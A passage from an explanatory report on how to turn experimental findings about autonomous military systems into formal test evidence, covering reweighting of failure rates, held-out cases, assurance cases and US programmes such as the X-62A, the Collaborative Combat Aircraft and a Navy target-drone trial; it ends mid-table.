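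This calculation supports the reformers' case for faults that a software update can fix, provided that someone finds the fault before it hurts anyone. It doesn't count the people harmed if the boat hits a ferry before the fix. It also depends on an honest estimate of the 30%, which the companies and programme offices that want to sell or field the boat have reasons to understate. An independent tester can correct their estimate even where the law doesn't require a full operational test.

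A service that fields systems faster also needs a reliable way to learn from failures in use. The House Armed Services Committee's 2026 proposal would create a programme to report, track and analyse AI incidents during development, testing and operations. The Defense Science Board had already pointed out that people learn a great deal about a system's performance after formal testing ends. If a service fields the patrol boat on experimental evidence and doesn't record when sailors have to take over, it will lack the information that was supposed to replace the test it skipped.

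## Carrying experimental findings into verification

Testers can turn an experimental finding, such as the patrol boat stopping among four vessels, into a test that would support a formal decision. They first reproduce and explain the behaviour. The programme then decides what to do about it, and testers check the remedy on cases that were not used to find or fix the problem.

### From a surprise to a testable statement

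A loose cable or an unusual wave might cause a single stop, so the team replays the scenario with the same software. If the boat stops only 30% of the time, three replays have a 34% chance of missing the behaviour, and ten replays have about a 3% chance.

Next the team looks for the cause. They might find from the logs that the route planner assumes every nearby vessel could turn towards the boat at once, which leaves no safe path among four vessels. To check this, engineers change only that assumption and run the scenario again. If the boat still stops, that assumption is not the cause, or is only part of it.

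The programme can then respond with a requirement, an operating limit, a monitor or some combination of them. Each needs a different test.

| Response | Example for the patrol boat | What testers then have to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Among up to six vessels that keep to the collision rules, the boat gets through the channel within ten minutes in at least 90% of passages | The success rate of one frozen version |
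| Operating limit | An operator takes over before the boat enters water with more than three vessels | Someone or something counts the vessels correctly, and the handover finishes in time |
| Monitor | Software alerts an operator when the boat has been stationary for two minutes | The monitor detects real stalls without too many false alarms |

The Department of Defense advises people who write requirements for autonomous systems to describe what the system should achieve, not how, and to ask for the minimum capability needed. For example, requiring a boat to slow down 300 metres from traffic would lock in one engineer's solution, and the boat could comply without ever getting through the traffic. The Department also wants clear boundaries between the autonomy, runtime assurance and fault management. If the planner holds the boat still to avoid a collision while the monitor commands it to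 leave the channel, engineers need to have decided beforehand which command takes priority.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires test teams to record the problems they discover, to inform later test planning, and to document unexpected or emergent behaviour. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. It does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The patrol boat's steering software may have learned this way.

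### Why experimental results are not failure rates

Civilian software engineers have long separated the two purposes. *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes between testing to find and remove defects and testing to assess how reliable the software already is. To assess reliability, testers have to choose cases at random from the mix the software will meet in use. Testers looking for defects tend to ignore that mix.

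Suppose an adaptive search reveals that the patrol boat often fails in narrow channels with low sun and a following sea, conditions that make up 1% of its passages. Testers run 100 passages in those conditions, and the boat fails 30. In 1,000 passages in other conditions, it fails once. Its failure rate in use is then about

0.01 × 30/100 + 0.99 × 1/1,000 = 0.00399, or 0.4%

Reporting that the boat fails 30% of the time would exaggerate its failure rate 75-fold. Pooling all the runs gives 2.8% (31 failures in 1,100 runs), which is still seven times too high. Leaving out the difficult runs gives 0.1%, which is four times too low.

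The estimate of 0.4% is also less certain than it looks. It would have been 0.5% if the boat had failed twice in the 1,000 ordinary passages, and 0.3% if it had not failed at all. To make the estimate more precise, the testers should mostly add ordinary passages, which interest an experimenter least. The engineers should still start with the difficult conditions, which make up 1% of passages but cause about three quarters of the failures.

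### Reweighting the runs

Testers can make the same correction one run at a time. They weight each run by the probability of its conditions in use divided by the probability that the testers would choose them. The difficult conditions make up 1% of use but 9.1% of the runs, so each difficult run gets a weight of 0.11 and each ordinary run gets 1.089. The weights of the 31 failures add up to 30 × 0.11 + 1.089, or about 4.4, and dividing by 1,100 runs gives 0.4% again.

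In an adaptive search, the probability of choosing a scenario changes from round to round. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) therefore divides by the average probability over all rounds, with larger rounds counting for more. Testers can use this method only if the search chose its scenarios at random with known probabilities, which rules out a search that always runs the highest-scoring scenario, like the one for the gap between fishing vessels.

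A few large weights can also dominate the estimate. If the search picks a scenario a thousand times less often than it occurs in use, a single failure in that scenario counts as a thousand. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits the weights by mixing ordinary cases into a sample aimed at likely failures. If testers draw a tenth of their runs from the ordinary mix of cases, no run can have a weight above 10.

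Reweighting cannot make up for conditions that the search never reached. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) notes that the method can fail when the sample does not cover the conditions of use. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports, for language models, that reweighting counts only failures that occurred in the sample. If the patrol boat also fails in fog and nobody tested it in fog, the corrected rate will still be too low.

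### When the weights are rough or unknown

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines two testers checking software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tests it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the software would be right 90.7% of the time. Both testers would get that answer on average if they reweighted their results to match this ratio, but they would lose some precision. The tester with only 100 cats relies on them for 57% of the answer, so that tester's 1,000 pictures give an estimate about as precise as 470 drawn at random would. Wiesbrock reports that in experiments even a rough statistical model of the conditions of use worked much better than a test set that ignored how common each case is.

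Nobody will know exactly how often the patrol boat meets low sun and a following sea in a narrow channel. If the navy estimates that this happens on 0.5% to 3% of passages, the failure rate lies between about 0.25% and 1%, and the testers should report that range. If the navy can't estimate the frequency, or expects an enemy to seek out those conditions, the only safe figure is the 30% failure rate measured in the worst conditions, and an operating limit may be more useful than an average.

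*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) treats the case where the mix of conditions in testing differs from the mix in use. Suppose the boat completes 200 passages by day and 100 by night without a failure. If the navy uses it in the same proportions, the testers can be 95% confident that it fails in less than 1% of passages. If the navy uses it only at night, only the 100 night passages count, and the limit rises to 3%. To support a 1% limit for any mixture of ten kinds of conditions, testers would need about 300 passages without a failure in each, or 3,000 altogether.

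### Fresh cases after a repair

After repairing the boat, engineers will rerun the 100 difficult passages. If the boat still fails some of them, the repair is incomplete. But passing all 100 shows only that it can handle those passages, because the engineers had studied them for weeks and might have tuned a setting until the last of the 30 failures disappeared. The boat could still fail a quarter of new passages in the same conditions.

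A better method is to generate 200 difficult passages at the start, give the engineers 100 and withhold the other 100 for testing. If the repaired boat passes all 100 withheld passages, the testers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 3% of such passages. Those conditions then add at most 0.03 percentage points to the overall failure rate, compared with 0.3 before the repair. The testers also need new ordinary runs, because a boat that moves through traffic more aggressively may have become more dangerous in open water.

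A held-out set loses its value as people use it. If engineers see which cases failed, those cases become part of development. Even if they see only the scores, using them to choose between versions biases the result. Suppose ten versions of the software all succeed 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated. The best of them will score about 94% on a set of 100 cases, and a programme that picks it on that basis will overestimate its success rate by about four percentage points.

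The Department of Defense requires this separation for the data used to test AI models. Developers and testers share one test set, but operational testers must also keep an independent set that shares no cases with the developers' data. This set should represent operations, include examples unlike the training data and grow over time. Held-out cases can still share a simulator's faults with the developers' data. If one simulator produced all 200 passages and renders low sun badly, the held-out half has the same fault.

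### Which experimental data testers can reuse

The Department of Defense expects testers to reuse experimental data in later, more comprehensive tests, but warns that the data may be biased or incomplete because the experiment covered limited conditions. This risk matters most for programmes that have no other data. Miller (2025), in *Then What?*, notes that some accelerated programmes may have to learn how a system performs and fits into operations from experiments alone.

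To judge whether earlier runs count, a later tester needs to know four things about them:

- **Configuration.** The record should identify the software and model versions, sensors, settings and vehicle, which may have been a surrogate.
- **Instruments.** If position data were accurate only to 20 metres, they cannot show whether the boat kept 50 metres clear with a margin of 10.
- **Conditions.** Besides weather and traffic, the record should include how the team chose each scenario, because later testers need this to calculate weights.
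- **Independence.** Later testers need to know whether the runs repeated one another, who chose them, and whether the manufacturer's engineers intervened.

Poor records can measurably reduce the confidence that assessors can justify. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers software that has failed twice when nobody is sure which of two kinds each failure was. To be safe, assessors calculate their confidence for every possible split and use the lowest result. With a complete log, they could have justified more confidence from the same runs.

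Miller also wants experimenters to record their assumptions about the mission so that others can recheck them as the technology matures. One experimental rifle scope for US Marines solved specific operational problems, but it needed batteries, and having to carry spares ruled it out for individual riflemen. Data on how well such a scope works remain valid but do not support issuing it.

### When a software change cancels earlier evidence

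A full record of the configuration also lets testers decide what to repeat after a change. Like the Defense Science Board, the Department of Defense recommends separating safety-critical software from the rest, which it calls "code isolation". Testers then repeat a comprehensive set of tests after a change to the collision-avoidance software, but run only a short check after a change to the colours on the operator's map. Code isolation requires money and a modular design at the start. The Department also warns that modular designs can hide growing dependencies between components. For example, a new video recorder that seems unrelated to steering could slow the processor that the route planner uses.

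Isolation helps less inside a learned model. Retraining can change the model's behaviour in conditions where nobody intended a change, and the Department of Defense notes that repeated training runs on the same data may produce different models. Its manual therefore requires test plans to specify when and how often developers train the models, what testing must follow, and how changes in performance relate to earlier tests.

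Engineers can sometimes measure how much of the old evidence still applies after a software change. They run the same random encounters in simulation with the old and new software. If the outcomes match in all 300 encounters, the engineers can be 95% confident that the versions differ in less than 1% of encounters. The new version can be worse than the old one only where they differ. So if earlier tests put the old failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the new rate is below 2% with at least 90% confidence. The confidence falls because either limit could be wrong. This reasoning holds only if the encounters resemble real use and the simulator would show any difference between the versions.

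### Testing as a continuum

Collins and Senechal (2023), in *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum*, argue that when operational testing comes last, realistic tests begin only when little time or money is left for repairs. Collins headed the Pentagon's developmental testing office at the time, and Senechal was test director at the Naval Air Systems Command. They propose setting up a single evaluation framework before a formal programme begins. It would list the decisions ahead and the information each one needs. Experiments, simulations and formal tests would all supply that information. In the Department of Defense's later version, testers classify data by context and use more than by the type of event that produced them.

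Collins and Senechal suggest using Bayesian statistics to combine evidence from several stages. Suppose testers start by treating every possible reliability of the patrol boat as equally likely. They then need 15 clean runs to reach an 80% probability that it avoids collision in at least 90% of encounters. If they already have 20 clean runs on a surrogate and count each as a quarter of a run on the final boat, they need only 10 more. If they count the surrogate runs in full, the boat passes with no verification runs.

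This shows how a continuum could remove the independent verdict, since the people who ran the experiments could settle the result by choosing how much their own data count. The Department of Defense describes continuous testing as work for a single test team, and acknowledges a conflict between the speed of testing and its quality. In *Proven Warfighting Capabilities Delivered at the Speed of Need* (2023), Hobson and Werner, then senior staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office, and their co-authors called for software testing that is "truly integrated, iterative, yet still independent". They also said that nobody had fully defined how government testers could work with software teams and keep their independence.

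A verdict can be independent without a separate phase of testing, however. Independent testers can share ranges, instruments and most data with developers if they keep control of a few decisions. They should choose the held-out cases, insist on a frozen version of the system, decide before seeing the final runs how much weight to give earlier data, and write the conclusions. In the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015), a working group on testing autonomy noted that test results alone do not imply certification. They are evidence for a board and a decision authority, who can still refuse certification. The law also still requires a separate operational test for major programmes.

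These controls do not remove every pressure. A tester who has spent two years helping engineers repair the boat may want it to pass, so someone who took no part in the repairs should lead the final evaluation. Some testers also doubt that operational testing can be continuous. Beyrodt, a test design director, called it "not executable" for systems with AI in the briefing *Test Design Policies and Practices* (2023). Beyrodt preferred to test the delivered capability in an initial operational test, then use follow-on operational tests to run regression tests of the AI, which check that changes have not broken anything.

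The evidence that finding faults late causes problems is stronger than the evidence that a continuum solves them. Collins and Senechal cite a Navy effort that tests mission tasks early and many organisations that already use parts of their approach. These examples show that the approach is workable, but not that it finds faults sooner or produces better systems.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, such as that the patrol boat is safe enough to cross the harbour mouth in daylight, and breaks it into smaller claims until each can be supported with evidence. For the boat, the smaller claims might be that it keeps clear of other vessels, does not block the channel, and hands control to an operator in time.

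The Department of Defense wants anyone writing an assurance case to list possible "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and to answer them. Experimental findings can serve as defeaters without reweighting. The boat's stop among four vessels is a defeater for the claim that it does not block the channel, even if nobody knows how often such a stop will happen. The writers can answer it with a repair and results from held-out passages, or narrow the claim to three vessels. Experiments therefore mostly contribute defeaters to an assurance case, and verification provides many of the answers.

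A well-organised assurance argument can still make assessors too confident. If the main claim depends on five smaller ones and assessors are 95% sure of each, the probability that all five are true could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how the possible errors are related. The Department of Defense acknowledges that overall confidence is hard to assess and that large assurance cases are costly and difficult to manage. In 2015 its working group found that existing assurance arguments were mostly manual, subjective and often not reusable. The 2025 guidebook provides software tools and templates for the method, but no comparison of programmes that did and did not use it.

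### Task-based certification

Experiments can help an authority set the boundaries between tasks in task-based certification. If the boat reliably passes three vessels but often stops among four, the authority might approve crossings with up to three. It can extend the approval after engineers repair the planner and testers verify the new version. The Department of Defense advises breaking each task into subtasks and measuring such things as accuracy, completion time and safety.

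As with any operating limit, testers have to verify that the boat or its operator can recognise when the limit applies. They also have to test tasks in combination. A boat certified separately for patrolling, crossing the harbour and docking might still fail when an operator interrupts a crossing and calls it back to dock.

The closest working precedent is the airworthiness system, in which authorities already approve named configurations for stated uses, with restrictions. The comparison with human qualification is weaker evidence, because a coxswain who qualifies by day brings general good sense to a first night passage, and nobody can assume the same of software. As a resource for the method, the Department of Defense cites a framework for writing requirements for information systems, which differ considerably from certified military vehicles.

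### Testing after acceptance

Testing after a system enters service can reveal the real mix of operating conditions, which experimenters usually don't know. If the patrol boat's logs show that 3% of its passages combine a narrow channel, low sun and a following sea, rather than the assumed 1%, the estimated failure rate of the unrepaired boat can be revised from 0.4% to 1% without repeating any runs. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a similar calculation that updates a risk limit when the conditions of use change. A programme can then run enough extra tests to restore the old limit, keep lowering the risk with a fixed number of tests, or combine the two.

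The Department of Defense requires programme managers to set in advance the criteria that will trigger new operational testing after fielding. Test plans must also provide for monitoring changes in the design or environment. The department adds regular tests in realistic scenarios and red teaming of the fielded system, though it warns that such tests can disrupt operations.

Service records have their own biases. If sailors learn to take over before every narrow channel, the logs will show few failures there, and the boat will look better than it is. A small fleet also accumulates passages slowly. If fifty boats each make one passage a day, a failure that occurs in 0.4% of passages will appear about every five days on average, but one that occurs once in a million passages will take about 55 years. Monitoring therefore cannot replace pre-service analysis of rare catastrophes.

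When monitoring reveals a problem, the Department of Defense wants operators to be able to return to an earlier software version or a safer mode. The earlier version's test evidence still applies as long as the boat's sensors, equipment and use have not changed since.

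## How US aircraft programmes have combined the two

Several US programmes for autonomous aircraft now run experiments alongside verification. Officials usually announce what their teams tried and what the service decided to buy, but they seldom publish how often something went wrong. Outsiders therefore know much more about the programmes' schedules than about what the teams learned.

### The X-62A and the first AI dogfights

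In August 2020, in a contest held under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, software from a small company called Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. The software had perfect information about its opponent's position, so nobody knew how well such an agent would fly a real fighter or whether it would follow the safety rules.

The programme's team put machine-learning agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. The agents first flew in December 2022, against simulated opponents, and the team found some differences between the flights and the simulations. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the agent off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical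 software over 21 test flights.

That is nearly 5,000 changed lines per flight on average, so the flights did not all test the same system. Even if all 21 flights had used one fixed version without a failure, the formula behind the patrol boat's 16 runs would give 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below 13%. The trials showed that a learned agent could fly close to another fighter under supervision, though DARPA did not say which side won. They could not establish how often an agent would break a safety rule with nobody aboard to stop it.

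Later programmes built on the result. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and the next step is combat beyond visual range.

### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is a US Air Force programme for semi-autonomous jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. Two prototypes are in testing, the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril. The Air Force ordered production versions about ten months after the first flight and before several of the main trials.

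| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | The YFQ-42A begins flight testing |
| October 2025 | The YFQ-44A begins flight testing |
| February 2026 | Both types have flown with tactical software from outside companies |
| April 2026 | A YFQ-42A crashes; ordinary operators run an exercise with the YFQ-44A |
| June 2026 | The Air Force orders both types into production |
| July 2026 | The YFQ-44A fires a missile; both types go to Creech Air Force Base |
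| October 2026 | An F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A in flight |
| November 2026 | The Air Force's drones fly in formation for the first time |
| December 2026 | Four aircraft leave for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise |

The programme's software design affects how its testers can combine experiments with verification. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who is in charge of buying the aircraft, described the design at a February 2026 panel, transcribed in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). "Flight autonomy" software keeps the aircraft flying safely, while "mission autonomy" software, which the Air Force buys separately, makes the tactical choices a pilot would make. The interfaces follow a common government design, so engineers can replace the mission software and keep the flight software. The day before the panel, an aircraft switched from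 one company's mission software to another's in flight.

Keeping the mission software separate from the flight software resembles the separation of safety-critical functions that the Defense Science Board recommends. If it works, experimenters can try new tactics every week without invalidating the evidence for the flight software. Testers still have to show that the mission software cannot put the aircraft into a state that the flight software can't handle.

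The wrong weight calculation behind the YFQ-42A's April crash showed that the separation does not make the flight software itself reliable. According to Ryan in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, General Atomics continued ground testing while flights were paused and held safety reviews before resuming them. A conventional check of the autopilot's figures against the aircraft's measured weight was the obvious way to find this fault, and an experiment with tactics would have been a poor one.

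### Operators as experimenters

The Air Force assigned the Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, to work out how to use the aircraft. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, told the panel that the key word in the unit's mission was "discover". As the effort moves from developmental testing to experimental operations, Jensen wants the unit to develop ideas "rather than worrying about validation and verification of system requirements".

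Other organisations still do that verification. An earlier statement from the U.S. Air Force describes a "learning campaign" in which the manufacturers lead developmental testing, testers at Edwards Air Force Base in California evaluate the aircraft independently, and the experimental unit assesses their operational use. The arrangement can work well if each group tells the others what it finds. The main danger is that officials will quote the unit's successes as if they were results of the independent evaluation.

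In April 2026 the Experimental Operations Unit ran its own exercise at Edwards with the YFQ-44A. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports that the unit's members, rather than engineers or test pilots, prepared and flew every sortie. The open questions were practical, such as how a small team would deploy the aircraft and keep it flying. Developmental testers supplied infrastructure and coordinated radio frequencies, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026). The YFQ-42A did not take part because of an earlier crash.

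The Jerusalem Post reported that Anduril made all taxi and flight tests semi-autonomous from the start, which delayed early milestones but let operators take over sooner. This suggests that some of the speed in April came from the work that had delayed those milestones the year before.

The panel gave two concrete examples of learning, both about people. When pilots first tried the tablet display for directing the drones, they wanted all the information and control over every small action. After watching the software perform a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and gave it broader instructions. Helfrich said the team had expected this change. The original display could have passed a test based on the pilots' original wishes, even though they would soon have found it cluttered.

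The other lesson came from debriefings. Software engineers had been searching through code to explain what the autonomy had done, and the unit soon decided that this would not work in a pilots' debriefing. Jensen would like a language model to explain what the aircraft did and why. That could help operators find puzzling decisions quickly, but a fluent explanation can be wrong, so engineers would have to check it against the recorded data.

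The officers on the panel also agreed that trust grows as crews repeatedly see the aircraft do what they expect. This is a reasonable way to train crews but a poor way to find a system's limits, because a pilot may become very confident after a hundred successful sorties in easy conditions that tested none of those limits.

### Ordering aircraft while testing continued

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded General Atomics and Anduril contracts for further development and production, covering at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* presents the awards as a sign that both aircraft meet rigorous mission requirements.

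The publicly known trials could not have shown that. Neither aircraft had fired a missile by then, only the YFQ-44A had taken part in the unit's April exercise, and the YFQ-42A had been flying again for less than four weeks. The Air Force may have had unpublished results that justified its statement, or the requirements for this decision may have been much narrower than "mission requirements" suggests.

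Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) reports that the first production aircraft ordered from Anduril will support more testing and validation before they enter operational service. Shephard estimates the contracts are worth about $4.5 billion, or $30 million an aircraft.

The Air Force also ordered the aircraft before choosing their tactical software. Three other firms were still competing to supply it, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*. Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones* reported that Helfrich was still "getting close" to a choice in late September.

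This order of decisions is defensible because replacing software costs much less than rebuilding aircraft, and the common interface is meant to make that replacement easy. But if a later operational test shows that the aircraft needs a better sensor or a larger fuel tank, the Air Force may have to modify many it has already bought. Helfrich accepted this kind of trade-off after the April exercise, arguing that an "85% solution" in service is better than a perfect one that never arrives. The figure is rhetorical, since only testing can show what the missing 15% contains.

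Congress may slow the programme. The Air Force asked for $2.37 billion for fiscal year 2027, including $1.37 billion for research and development. The House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would cut the research and development money by nearly $137 million, or about 10%, according to MeriTalk.

### Creech and the "rapid" testing procedure

From 20 to 24 July 2026 the experimental unit took both types to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The Air Force wants to operate the drones from scattered bases with few people and little equipment, and the unit needed to find out what that would involve. Operators serviced and refuelled aircraft, loaded inert missiles and launched them again, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026), which mentions only the YFQ-44A. They also flew the drones near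 crewed aircraft and ran simulated scenarios to inform future requirements.

The exercise brought experimentation and formal evaluation closer together than any other part of the programme. Staff from the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, the service's independent operational test agency, watched it under what the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests collaborative combat aircraft at Creech AFB* calls a new, rapid operational testing procedure. The centre's commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, said test teams could use such exercises to gather data continuously for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process".

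One advantage of the procedure is that independent testers saw for themselves how ordinary operators did representative work, and did not have to rely on the manufacturer's summary. The time a crew needs to refuel and rearm an aircraft is useful evidence of suitability, even if nobody has set a pass mark. Testers who attend early can also tell the unit what to measure so that they can use its data later.

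Other features of an exercise like this make the data harder to use in a verdict:

- The unit was still developing its procedures. A crew that relaunches an aircraft faster on Friday than on Monday may have improved through practice, so neither time need represent an ordinary squadron.
- The Air Force had not chosen its mission software. Any tactical behaviour that the testers saw may have come from a product that never enters service.
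- Friedel's staff observed the event, and the Air Force's account does not credit them with designing it. Operators trying to learn have no reason to cover the conditions that a later verdict will require.

The Air Force says the sorties demonstrated reliability, but says only that there were "multiple". Showing even a modest 90% reliability at 80% confidence takes 16 sorties without a failure, and each of the two types would need its own 16 because they are different aircraft. According to *Fury Loyal Wingman Arrives At Creech AFB For Agile Combat Deployment Trials* (Rogoway and Altman, 2026), a spokesperson said the service was withholding further details for operational security. Security is a fair reason not to describe a weakness, but withholding the details also prevents outsiders from checking the reliability claim.

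"Rapid" could mean that testers start collecting data earlier and reach the usual standard sooner, or that officials make fielding decisions on less evidence than before. Friedel's statement is compatible with both. If the CCA legally counts as a major programme, as its budget suggests, the Air Force will still have to complete a separate operational test before full-rate production. The new procedure could matter most for the aircraft that enter service before then.

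### The missile shots

Earlier in July, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) describes the steps testers completed before the shot. They first flew the aircraft with an inert missile attached to check its handling. They then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon, and confirmed in a simulated environment that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely.

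This was closer to verification than to discovery, because the testers knew what should happen at each step. The shot could have failed in several ways, for example if the missile had not separated cleanly or the aircraft had mishandled the release command. Officials could also compare their computer models with a real launch for the first time.

But the missile was inert and the target was digital, a spokesperson confirmed to Stassis (2026) in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*. The shot therefore did not show that the combination could find and destroy a real aircraft that was trying to escape. It was also only one success, and a system that fails half the time will pass a single trial half the time. General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapon programmes, nevertheless said the tests provided "operational validation" of the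 firing sequence. The Department of Defense's own terms require validation to use the most realistic environment achievable, which one shot in secluded airspace did not provide. The Air Force's term "live-fire test" can also mislead, because US acquisition law uses it for tests of survivability and lethality.

White said the aircraft could carry out the sequence autonomously within limits set by a pilot, while the Air Force says a human always decides whether to release a weapon. The two statements are consistent if the person gives permission and the software then performs the steps. Testers still have to verify what happens between permission and release, for example if the operator withdraws permission just as the data link fails, or if a friendly aircraft enters the area.

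The YFQ-42A then fired its own missile at the end of the autumn. Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that it fired from an internal weapons bay, again at a digital target. Launching from inside a bay adds a different risk, because the missile has to clear the doors and the disturbed air around them. The YFQ-44A's test could not have shown whether a missile would do so safely on the YFQ-42A.

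### Flying with other aircraft

By February, an F-22 pilot had directed a surrogate for the CCA in flight. In October the Air Force repeated the test with a real YFQ-44A. The pilot gave broad instructions and the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The Air Force plans to use the data for software integration and developmental testing, so what officials called a demonstration may still help engineers. The test involved only one pilot and one drone, so it does not show how many drones a pilot could manage in combat. Jensen had told the panel in February that managing other aircraft in a formation was already mentally demanding for pilots.

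In November, the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) drones flew together for the first time, using software from Shield AI. They also practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). Flights with several drones give testers their first chance to see emergent behaviour between real CCAs. Two drones might each follow a sensible rule and still spoil each other's attack, like the three patrol boats that all give way to one another.

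The next step is Emerald Flag, an exercise that the Air Force's 96th Test Wing leads in Florida. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported on 3 December that two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As had flown there from Creech earlier that month. The journey of roughly 1,785 miles was itself a useful trial, since neither type can refuel in the air.

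The experimental unit's director of operations, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, said in September that the exercise would be the first to use the drones in a combined attack with older and newer crewed fighters. He expected lessons about trust to be as valuable as technical ones, such as whether the radio works. As of 3 December, the Air Force had published no results.

A big exercise can reveal coordination problems, but it is a poor way to measure what the drones contribute, because the crewed fighters might have carried out a successful attack alone. The planners could learn more by flying the same attack with and without the drones, and by counting how often pilots ignored them, corrected them or sent them away. Those counts would also test Bartlett's idea about trust, because a crew may say it trusts a drone and still keep it well away from the fight.

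### The Navy's two target drones

On 11 December 2025 the US Navy flew two BQM-177As at its Point Mugu range in California. These small jets normally serve as targets, but here they stood in for a future combat drone. Southern Maryland News Net reports that a virtual F/A-18 fighter, acting as mission leader, ordered them to defend two or more patrol areas. Shield AI's software flew the real jets, and when two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter the areas, the jets responded as ordered.

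A good deal could have gone wrong in what the Navy called a "successful demonstration", although the organisers of such events often know the outcome in advance. According to a Navy official, it was the first time the team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the visual range of its remote operator. The software had to control two real jets and combine them with simulated aircraft in one scenario, so a delayed message or a wrong position could have sent a jet to the wrong place. An August flight had already checked the control laws and basic autonomous behaviour, so the main new risk was in coordinating the aircraft.

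The published account does not include the standard for success, however. A jet that turned towards an intruder after ten seconds and one that turned after two minutes might both have "responded according to their mission tasking". It also omits how many times the team ran the scenario, whether the simulated enemies changed their approach, and whether anyone had to intervene. The event could have been a proper experiment with measured results, or a rehearsed scenario that the team stopped as soon as it worked. The public evidence supports only the conclusion that the parts worked together at least once.

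The same account also treats the flight as validation that surrogates speed up the testing of autonomy, but one successful flight can't show this. The Navy would need to compare the time and money spent with what the same work would have taken on an operational aircraft, and check how many of the findings still held on that aircraft. The Navy official's figure of 16 months for the whole effort is a useful start, but there is no figure to compare it with.

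### A low-cost flight of an autonomous safety system

*Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes a cheaper kind of surrogate test and reports more of its results. The paper covers an autonomous flight termination system, which ends a missile's flight if the missile leaves its permitted area. In older systems, a person on the ground sends the command by radio. The new system compares the missile's GPS position with preprogrammed boundaries and can end the flight without a command from the ground, so testers can use it beyond the range of ground transmitters.

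Programme managers are reluctant to adopt an unfamiliar safety device, because a missile's whole test schedule would then depend on it. Agte and colleagues argue that pressure to pass milestone reviews discourages managers from taking such risks, even when the new technology is better. They propose testing the device separately, before any missile programme depends on it, so that engineers are free to discover failures, redesign it and test it again.

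On 13 September 2025 a crewed NASA aircraft carried the system, with a new radio transmitter for its data. The aircraft deliberately crossed the virtual boundaries, as a stray missile might. As intended, the system issued a termination command after each crossing and after a simulated loss of GPS, and disabled itself once it had passed a set gate. The radio link captured more than 99.99% of the data, and the few losses coincided with banked turns, when the aircraft blocked its own antenna. The flight cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods.

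The reasoning behind the flight was experimental, but most of the flight was verification, because each boundary crossing had one correct response, set in advance. The best argument for this strategy is that it leaves testers free to discover failures, but the device passed and the flight had none. The result can still support a manager's decision to consider the device, because the testers used operational boundaries and exposed the device to the data flows it would encounter on a missile.

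A missile accelerates and vibrates far more than a crewed aircraft, so the device still needs testing under those conditions. Testers also need to know how often it would destroy a missile that was flying correctly. Deliberate boundary crossings only measure how often it fails to stop a stray missile. To measure false alarms, testers could fly many permitted paths close to the boundary, perhaps with poor GPS reception, and count the unwanted commands. That would be a better use of the strategy's freedom than more clear violations, and each extra flight on a recoverable aircraft would cost much less than a missile.

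### Which claims about faster learning can be checked

Officials make several claims about the speed of the CCA programme, and outsiders can check some of them.

| Claim | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
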